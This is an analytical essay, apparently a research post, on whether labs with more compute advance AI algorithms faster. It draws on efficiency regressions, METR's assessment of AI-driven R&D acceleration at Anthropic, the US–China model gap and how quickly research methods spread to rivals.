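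The second column fits the claim about chips better, because xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all rank above DeepSeek. I don't put much weight on it, though.

The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, and each developer's factor is based on only a few models. The same regression puts Nvidia's large models more than 100,000 times behind DeepSeek's, which isn't believable. It also ranks xAI first, but Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size.

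Two features of the method limit what it can show about research speed. If a lab with many chips invents something and everyone else adopts it within months, the regression counts the gain as shared progress rather than crediting the lab. The regression treats each developer's advantage as constant over the whole period, so it can show who was ahead on average but not who was improving faster. Efficiency also varies widely within a single company. After accounting for developer and release date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

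### Methods that work better at scale

A lab with more chips can gain more from a method even if another lab discovered it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the innovations responsible for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in the training efficiency of language models between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time. Most had raised efficiency by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

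They found much larger gains by comparing how two designs improve as compute grows. The LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, processes text one word at a time. The Transformer, which replaced it, processes all the words at once and underlies nearly every current language model. According to Epoch AI, an early version of the study found that an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a Transformer to perform equally well at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. The revised version gives 7.9 and 29 at similar scales.

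The factor grows because a Transformer improves more than an LSTM with each increase in compute. According to the study's fitted curves, ten times the compute removes about 19% of a Transformer's avoidable error in predicting text, but only 14% of an LSTM's. The switch to Transformers therefore made a tenfold compute lead more valuable, even between labs that switched on the same day.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 training budgets of about 10²² operations. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early Transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. On a logarithmic scale, these two scale-dependent innovations make up 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain.

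The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so projecting to 10²³, as the early version did, means extrapolating about a million times beyond them. If the gap between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total for 2023 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers but not large LSTMs, and better tuning of LSTMs might close part of the gap.

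The share of progress that depends on scale is uncertain in both directions. Gundlach and colleagues give a constant factor of 2 to mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model runs for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that put the factor at 7 and 20 and found that it grows with compute. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. Dwarkesh's *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes small training runs that combined public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data contributed a factor of 12 and the newer designs a factor of 3.7. Better data may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to absorb text of mixed quality.

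### Does it take scale to find them?

Gundlach and colleagues expect labs with more compute both to gain more from new methods and to find them first, because small experiments can miss methods whose benefits depend on scale. Forethought adds that scale can make up for a lack of research taste. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so nobody would need much skill to notice the difference.

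In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested methods that they expected to help only at scale, using two versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two of these methods, multi-query attention and sparse attention, save memory or computation when a model relates words to one another. To perform as well as the unmodified version, the smaller model needed about 1.5 times as much compute with multi-query attention and 1.9 times as much with sparse attention. In the larger model, both methods nearly matched the unmodified version, but a lab with only enough compute for the smaller test would have rejected them.

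Neither method beat the unmodified model at either size, so the experiment doesn't show that either would eventually do so. Methods that should have helped equally at any scale also helped less at the larger size, with the gain from the best combination falling from a factor of 3.5 to 1.8. The paper's larger figures, 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, come from other researchers' published results.

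The Transformer fits poorly with the view that the best methods can be identified only at large scale, because it was already several times better than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, about a second's work for one H100. Chinchilla scaling fits that view better, because the old and new scaling rules give similar results in small runs and differ mainly in large ones.

Large experiments also help a lab reject methods that don't work at scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Josephson (2025) uses a similar point in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* to answer Davidson's argument that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. A "small" experiment at a leading lab may use hundreds of H100s, which is tiny compared with a frontier training run but more than most outsiders can afford.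 It may be large enough to show which methods improve with scale.

### How much compute did past inventions take?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced them.

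| Innovation | Introduced by | Operations in the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, a training procedure (2017) | German university researchers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer (2017) | Google | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run Transformers (2022) | US university researchers | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling (2022) | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10²³ |
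| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Meta | 3.9 × 10²³ |

About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American chip controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

Counting innovations gives a minor improvement the same weight as the Transformer. Weighting them by value might strengthen Barnett's case, because the Transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and its inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips.

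However, papers mostly report the experiments that worked. If a lab tests 20 ideas for each one it publishes, its papers leave out the compute used on the other 19, and a lab with more chips might have its greatest advantage in running those unpublished tests. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement also grew about 2.5-fold per year. If that continues, a typical one will need around 10²⁴ operations in 2028, more than three times the training compute of GPT-3.

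### Who invented what?

Companies introduced 29 of Barnett's 36 innovations, and universities introduced the other seven. Epoch AI's Anson Ho sees a similar pattern in the most important advances. Modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which have far more compute than most of their rivals. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how models improve with size, data and compute. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Ho grants that some of these inventions may not have needed much compute, but still finds it telling that compute-rich labs made them.

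The three cases don't support the claim equally well. Many labs had enough compute to run the original Transformer experiments, so a shortage of chips can't explain why they didn't invent the Transformer. The Chinchilla experiments took about 2,600 times as much compute, which few labs could have spared in 2022. Reasoning models are probably somewhere in between. The idea may take little compute to try, but Ho thinks this kind of training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, so a lab had to have a strong model before it could see the benefit.

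DeepSeek is the best-known case of a lab with less compute finding better algorithms. Its multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses what a model stores about earlier text, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users. Its group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has a model answer each question several times and rewards the answers that beat the group's average, which removes the need to train a second model to estimate how well the first is doing.

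DeepSeek made both with fewer chips than the leading American labs, but it wasn't short of compute by most standards. The published experiments for MLA took more compute than those for Chinchilla scaling and about 3,900 times as much as those for the Transformer. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need four or five days to do that much computation. DeepSeek's record shows that a lab can make important discoveries without having the most chips, but not that it can make them with very few.

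### Does scarcity force efficiency?

Some people argue that a shortage of chips makes researchers more inventive. Lin Junyang, who worked on Alibaba's Qwen models, raised the possibility on a panel in January 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin said that rich labs sometimes seem to waste chips on training things that turn out not to be useful. Lin also said that scarcity forces Chinese teams to improve algorithms and infrastructure in ways they otherwise would not, according to Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

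Ho suggests that a lab far behind on compute has good reason to gamble on unusual methods, because it will stay behind if it uses proven ones. A lab with much larger training runs loses more if a gamble fails, so it may prefer methods that already work.

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual evidence that a lab with less compute can find better algorithms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats it as an example of innovation under constraint because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Sanderson and colleagues report that its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B performed about as well or worse after 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips.

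That elevenfold difference is real, but DeepSeek looks especially efficient when compared with Meta. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, Meta's large models are among the least efficient of any major developer's, while OpenAI's are about four times as efficient as DeepSeek's. These estimates are rough, but they provide no evidence that a shortage of chips has made DeepSeek more efficient than the labs with the most chips. The example also leaves out the many labs that were short of chips and invented nothing notable.

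A shortage of compute probably affects what researchers work on more than how quickly they make discoveries. A lab short of memory will look for ways to save it, and may find methods that a lab with more memory overlooked. But the lab with more memory also wants efficient methods, because it can use the savings to train a better model. Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale, so a lab with more chips could gain even more from them.

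People facing the compute shortage don't describe it as an advantage overall. Lin said on the same panel that serving existing commitments took up most of Alibaba's compute, while American labs could put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", rather than money.

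### Separating chips from everything that comes with them

Even if labs with more compute did improve their algorithms faster, compute might not be the reason, because those labs also pay more. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. If higher pay attracts better researchers, a simple comparison between labs would overstate the effect of compute.

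Good algorithms may also lead labs to use more compute. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that labs choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms perform, for instance in smaller experiments. A lab with a promising method may then pay for a larger training run. Ho, whose estimate of algorithmic progress Whitfill criticized, accepts that correcting for this effect could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

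Secrecy, by contrast, makes the richest labs look less inventive than they are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep many of their methods secret, so a list like Barnett's, which draws on models with published designs, will miss those methods. Such a list also favors developers that cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3.

Labs' algorithms are also hard to compare because some methods help more at larger scale. Suppose two labs use identical methods, but one trains much larger models. If researchers measure both against an LSTM, the lab with larger models will seem to have better algorithms. If they measure each against an ordinary Transformer of its own size, neither lab will have an advantage. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, doesn't have enough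 data to test whether progress depends on scale, so it assumes that it doesn't.

Researchers could remove that last problem by running each lab's training methods from successive years at the same series of compute levels. To learn whether chips caused the improvements, they would also need data on each lab's yearly staff, pay and experiment compute, including the compute used on failed ideas.

A sudden change in compute unrelated to a lab's own success would be even more informative. The American chip controls of October 2022 may have caused such a change. If more compute helps labs find better algorithms faster, Chinese labs' methods should have improved more slowly relative to American labs' methods after the controls than before. Stockpiled and smuggled chips would make this comparison less reliable, as would any change in hiring.

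The cleanest test would be for one lab to give randomly chosen research teams twice the usual experiment compute, then compare how much each group's discoveries improve a large training run. Pay, secrecy and access to earlier results would be the same for all teams. If the teams with twice the compute produced 1.4 times as much improvement as the others, the exponent on experiment compute would be about 0.5, close to Greenblatt's guess.

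## Is AI already speeding up the best-supplied labs, and is the gap widening?

Outsiders can't run that experiment, but METR got a partial look at one well-supplied lab's own records. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help accounted for most of the acceleration.

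The scenarios predict a speed-up like this for a lab with plenty of chips. It is harder to tell whether the chips caused this one, and whether rivals with fewer chips are falling further behind.

### How METR measured the speed

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

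The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

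METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 1.9 times. METR says its estimate is substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

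### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers.

The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny. Readers would need both to work out how much the chips contributed. They can debate the trend in AECI but have to take the 80% largely on trust. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety work.

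There is some reason to trust METR's judgment here. Anthropic gave it free use of its models but no other compensation, and METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. METR also contradicted Anthropic's public risk report from August, which had put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

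The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

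### AI help or a new way of training?

A lab's models can improve faster for reasons unrelated to automated researchers. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and labs turned to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain much of the speedup.

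The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration occurred mainly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If so, a rival with fewer chips could get the same boost once it masters the method.

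METR's view of late 2025 allows for some of this. People disagree about what has kept the pace high since then. If the cause is reasoning training, the pace should stay near its new level, whereas AI help should keep raising it as the AI gets better at research, unless the remaining improvements get harder to find just as quickly.

The AECI data don't yet separate these possibilities. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a different pattern also fits well, with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterward. Mythos models are larger than those in the preceding Opus family, so the jump could come from model size, in which case AI help would account for less of the increase.

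Unreleased models strengthen the case that progress is accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone could be explained by only a single jump at Mythos, but the internal models rule that out. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Continued acceleration after Mythos is some evidence that AI is speeding up research, though a few data points from one company can't settle the question.

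### How much of the speed-up came from chips?

Doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Cotra works backward from METR's result:

1. Training compute grew no faster than before, so better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. If algorithms account for two-thirds of ordinary progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double.
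2. If labor and experiment compute matter about equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, researchers have to work roughly 2.5² times as fast, or about six times. Cotra's range is four to nine.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes a larger speed-up still, which Cotra puts at perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models, so the two figures roughly agree. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also noted earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be.

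The second step assumes that Anthropic didn't give its faster researchers extra chips. Tadepalli thinks the company would have had a strong incentive to do so, because researchers who produce more ideas need more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but faster growth in experiment compute could still be the cause.

METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the company expanded its experiment compute in proportion to the boost from AI, Greenblatt's formula would attribute 55% of that share to labor and 45% to compute. AI would then account for 44% of the acceleration and the extra experiments for 36%.

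To produce the same measured acceleration without extra experiment compute, researchers would have to work about five times as fast under the same formula. If experiment compute rises in step with labor, both need to rise only 2.5-fold. AI could then be helping researchers about half as much, provided that the lab has enough chips for the extra experiments.

That would support the claim that chips speed up research. A lab short of chips could give its researchers the same AI assistants and still gain less, since it couldn't test the extra ideas. Some of Anthropic's employees describe their work this way. One told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", as quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

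However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do and has no record of what Anthropic did. Diverting chips to experiments from customers or training runs gets more costly the more a lab takes. According to Barlark, AI would account for the full 80% if that cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment. Tadepalli finds the second possibility hard to believe, because allocating compute is one of a lab's main concerns. Estimates of the split between AI and chips will rest on assumptions until Anthropic publishes how its experiment compute grew from month to month.

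### What a 26% share says about speed

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and people supervised the work.

Automating a share of the work can speed up algorithmic progress by a much smaller percentage. If Claude did 26% of the tasks instantly and people did the rest exactly as before, the staff could get through 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35, times as much work. By Kwa's formula, this would make algorithmic progress 3% to 11% faster.

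The true effect could be far larger than the formula suggests, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. If an engineer directs the research but uses Claude to write code five times as fast, the research speeds up without raising Claude's share. The effect could also be smaller if Claude mainly leads routine projects, or projects that nobody would have bothered with otherwise.

The dates also suggest that the share of work Claude leads and the speed of progress are different things. METR's acceleration begins in October 2025, and Claude still led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. Claude-led work therefore can't explain how the acceleration began, although ordinary coding help might have contributed. The growing share may matter more for future models, since discoveries take time to reach a finished model.

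Anthropic has tested research judgment more directly by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is relevant to research taste, but choosing a good next step is a small part of deciding what to study. METR also found that AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

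### Is the gap with China widening?

If compute-rich labs gain more from AI help, Chinese models should be falling further behind American ones. The gap is usually measured in months, but that is a poor test here, as in *AI 2027*, because the pace of progress is changing.

Suppose a Chinese lab was seven months behind an American one in October 2025, when both were gaining 15 points a year on a capabilities index. The Chinese lab was therefore about 9 points behind. The American lab then doubles its pace to 30 points a year. The table shows where the Chinese lab would stand a year later.

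| Chinese lab's pace after October 2025 | Lag in October 2026 | Gap in index points |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 9.5 months | 24 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 7.1 months | 18 |
| Twice as fast | 3.5 months | 9 |

In the middle row, the Chinese lab is still about seven months behind, but the gap in points has doubled. If both labs double their pace, the lag in months halves even though the gap in points stays the same. So a steady or shrinking lag is weak evidence against a widening gap, unless American progress has been steady.

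In January 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier on its index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Anthropic's May estimate of "at least several months" fits nearly all of that range. Neither estimate shows whether AI help has widened the gap, because Epoch AI calculated its figure only a few months into the acceleration that METR measured, and Anthropic's is too vague to compare with Epoch AI's.

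METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers does not show that the rest of the industry is accelerating less than Anthropic, because it includes Anthropic's own models, combines American and Chinese developers, and may partly reflect differences in how closely developers tune models to benchmarks.

### Why is the lead in models shorter than the lead in chips?

The national ratio of 7 to 1 amounts to nearly 20 months of growth in compute. If chips alone set the pace, Chinese models should trail by about that long, but they trail by an average of seven months.

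Much of the difference disappears when the comparison is between labs. Parrack's 3.5-fold ratio amounts to a lag of just under 13 months. If the American lab, which has more customers to serve, devotes only half its compute to research and the Chinese lab devotes 80%, as in the earlier example, the lag in research compute is about eight months, which nearly matches the measured average.

But the 50% and 80% figures are illustrative, and Anthropic's filing suggests that some American labs keep more of their compute for their own use. If serving customers takes 30% of the American lab's compute, the research lag is about eleven months, which leaves four months unexplained. Serving customers probably explains part of the puzzle, and more of it at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

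Copying could account for the rest. A Chinese lab that learns from a released American model doesn't have to repeat all the research behind it. Copying would also tie the lag to when American companies release their models, because a rival can't train on the outputs of a model it can't access. Anthropic gives copying as one reason the American lead is narrow.

The idea that American labs waste their advantage has less support. The unsuccessful training that Lin Junyang described is a normal part of research, and OpenAI's large models ranked above DeepSeek's in efficiency in the regression by Mertens and colleagues.

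The seven months may also be an underestimate. A lab that trains its models with benchmarks in mind can raise their scores by more than their usefulness. METR suggests that Anthropic does this less than other developers, and if that's correct, benchmarks understate its lead. Bot Mutiny also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can't measure how much better the next one is.

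Unreleased models are a stronger reason to think the true lead is longer. An American lab uses its best internal model for research, perhaps months before the public sees it, while comparisons like Epoch AI's use released models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have more powerful models than the public does, and far more compute to run them with. If an American lab's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and a Chinese rival has nothing better than its latest release, then a seven-month lag between public models means the rival's research tools are eleven months behind. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so the true lead is longer only to the extent that American labs' internal models are further ahead of their public ones than Chinese labs' are.

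Customers and copying help explain why Chinese models are as close as they appear, while benchmark tuning and unreleased models suggest that they are further behind than they appear. The first two seem enough to explain a seven-month lag between labs without assuming that chips matter little for research.

### Does more compute bring a larger AI speed-up?

No public data yet link a lab's compute to how much AI speeds up its research. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show how the speed-up changes with compute. Anthropic could have gained just as much from AI with half the chips, or much of the gain could have come from the extra experiments that the additional chips made possible.

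Comparisons between American labs don't help much either. nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's models are now improving faster than OpenAI's, but the two companies adopted new training methods at different times, and neither has published a history of its experiment compute to compare with its rate of progress.

To learn whether AI speeds up research more at labs with more compute, evaluators would need to take the same measurements at several labs with different amounts of compute. For each lab, they would need the pace of algorithmic progress before and after its researchers began to rely on AI, the compute available for experiments in both periods, and the quality of the models its researchers used. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access to its internal data and have them monitor measures that include compute allocation. The same access at a lab with a quarter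 of the chips would help answer this question more than a second evaluation of Anthropic.

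## How quickly do research methods reach a rival?

A lab that learns how a rival's method works can skip most of the failed experiments behind it. If methods spread quickly, a lab with few chips can use discoveries that it could not have made with its own compute, and the leader's faster research speeds up both labs. The value of a research lead therefore depends on how long the leader can keep its methods secret.

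### How a method leaves the lab

Research methods used to reach rivals mainly through published papers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. They thought that by then methods spread mainly through employees changing companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that trade secret law doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover a worker's general knowledge and skill. According to AI Futures Project, companies hire away each other's top researchers and question them about technical secrets. Researchers also gossip. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, describe hearing about one AI company from friends at another.

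Released models give away some methods too. When a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, outsiders can work out a good deal about how it trained the model. Competitors learn less from a closed model, but they can still question it and read its model card, where the developer describes its tests and behavior. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that anyone can see that a model reasons before it answers, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

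Knowing that something is possible can be enough to get a rival to work on it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has a breakthrough, others realize they can do it too.

Spies need far less data to steal a method than a finished model. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to *AI 2027*, counts a leak of one kilobyte of a lab's most useful secrets in a month as a serious breach. That is less than a page of text, while a model's weights take up about two terabytes. Dean estimated that around 1,000 employees at a leading American lab had broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human channels, including careless conversation. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive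 conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The engineer had a one-way ticket out of the country, according to a filing described by Constantin (2026) in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. These are allegations, and they don't show that any method reached a rival.

### How long copying has taken

| Original | What others built | Delay after the original became public |
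|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Gopher, a better model from DeepMind | 7 months |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B, Meta's deliberate reproduction | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, 2020), which predicts the shapes of proteins | RoseTTAFold, a somewhat weaker academic version | about 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024), the first reasoning model | Reasoning models from several labs | a few months |

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, covers how other developers came to build models like GPT-3. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model, but they didn't realize how useful it would be until GPT-3 was publicized. Without OpenAI's papers, another developer might have needed about six more months to discover this, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. For developers in general, the main obstacle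 was a lack of compute.

The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design, because DeepMind didn't publish the details until the day RoseTTAFold was published. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

The delays in the table are measured from when the public heard about the original, which can be long after its discovery. Buck and Anders note that OpenAI had an early version of o1 by November 2023, ten months before releasing it. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Even if that is true, OpenAI may have had the method to itself for most of a year. A lab that took four months from the announcement to reproduce it would have been 14 months behind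 OpenAI's early version.

Buck and Anders guess that, for an outsider who already hears a lot of gossip, working inside a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Their guess is about information that helps make AI safe and leaves out the time needed to use it, so it doesn't measure how long rivals take to copy a method.

### How far behind can a copier fall?

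Suppose the laggard can copy every method d months after the leader discovers it. Its methods are then never more than d months behind the leader's, however fast the leader's research goes. This is the main objection to the idea that a research lead keeps growing.

Kokotajlo conceded a version of this point in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), which corrects an earlier essay that had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world.) Kokotajlo compares two rival projects to identical cars that speed up on a highway ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public sources, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance then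 grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

The gap in progress can still become very large. Suppose the leader has 3.5 times as many chips as the laggard, neither lab adds more, and the laggard does no research of its own but copies every method after six months. At the ordinary pace, the leader's algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| | Ordinary pace | Ten times the ordinary pace |
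|---|---|---|
| Delay in copying methods | 6 months | 6 months |
| Extra time for better methods to make up for having fewer chips | 14 months | 1.4 months |
| Laggard's total lag in effective compute | 20 months | 7.4 months |
| Leader's algorithmic efficiency ÷ laggard's | 1.7 | 243 |
| Leader's effective compute ÷ laggard's | 6 | 850 |

When the leader speeds up tenfold, the laggard ends up less than half as many months behind, but its disadvantage in effective compute grows from 6-fold to 850-fold. The shorter lag helps the laggard if it only needs an AI that can do a particular job, but the gap in effective compute may matter more if the two labs' AIs compete directly. Kokotajlo conjectures that as technological progress speeds up, the lead in years needed for a decisive advantage shrinks in proportion. If so, a six-month copying delay becomes more valuable to the leader as research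 accelerates.

A real laggard also does its own research, so the gap takes time to get that large. Suppose two labs start with equally good methods, and the leader improves them at ten times the ordinary pace, 1.9 times as fast as the laggard does. After six months, the leader's methods are about 14 times as efficient as the laggard's, but the laggard is less than three months behind, even without copying anything. Its lag reaches six months only after about 13 months. From then on, copying stops the lag from growing. An intelligence explosion that lasts less than a year could therefore end before copying does much to limit the lead. Copying would help sooner if the labs discovered different methods, because each could use the other's.

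Methods may also spread gradually. In a model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a follower does its own research and also closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. In Gan's example, that share is about 11%, and a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to learn as the gap closes. With as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Compute therefore matters a great deal in this example, even though most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader. But Gan assumed the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, and the 81% follows from those assumptions rather than from data on real labs.

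### Copying takes chips too

Epoch AI points out that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's new model would need perhaps three months to train its own. In that time, a leader working at ten times the ordinary pace would make two and a half years' worth of normal algorithmic progress.

A rival that copies a method also has to run experiments. Rethink Priorities estimates that Meta spent about $6 million on compute to reproduce GPT-3, while OpenAI had spent about $49 million to create it. Part of the saving came from better chips. Meta's final training run cost only $1.7 million, so more than 70% of its compute spending went to trial and error and other preliminary work, compared with about 75% for OpenAI. These rough estimates suggest that copying made the whole project cheaper but didn't remove the need for experiments.

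Epoch AI reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. They could save most of the money they spend on experiments if they could simply take working methods from American labs. But the figures don't separate experiments on new ideas from those needed to get copied methods working, so the companies may be copying a lot and still need many chips to do it.

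Leaders also learn methods from laggards. Leading labs read academic papers, study open models, and hire researchers from labs with less compute. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A laggard that publishes its methods while the leader keeps its methods secret may reveal more than it learns.

### Why shared methods don't remove the lead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer gets better performance from the same spending.

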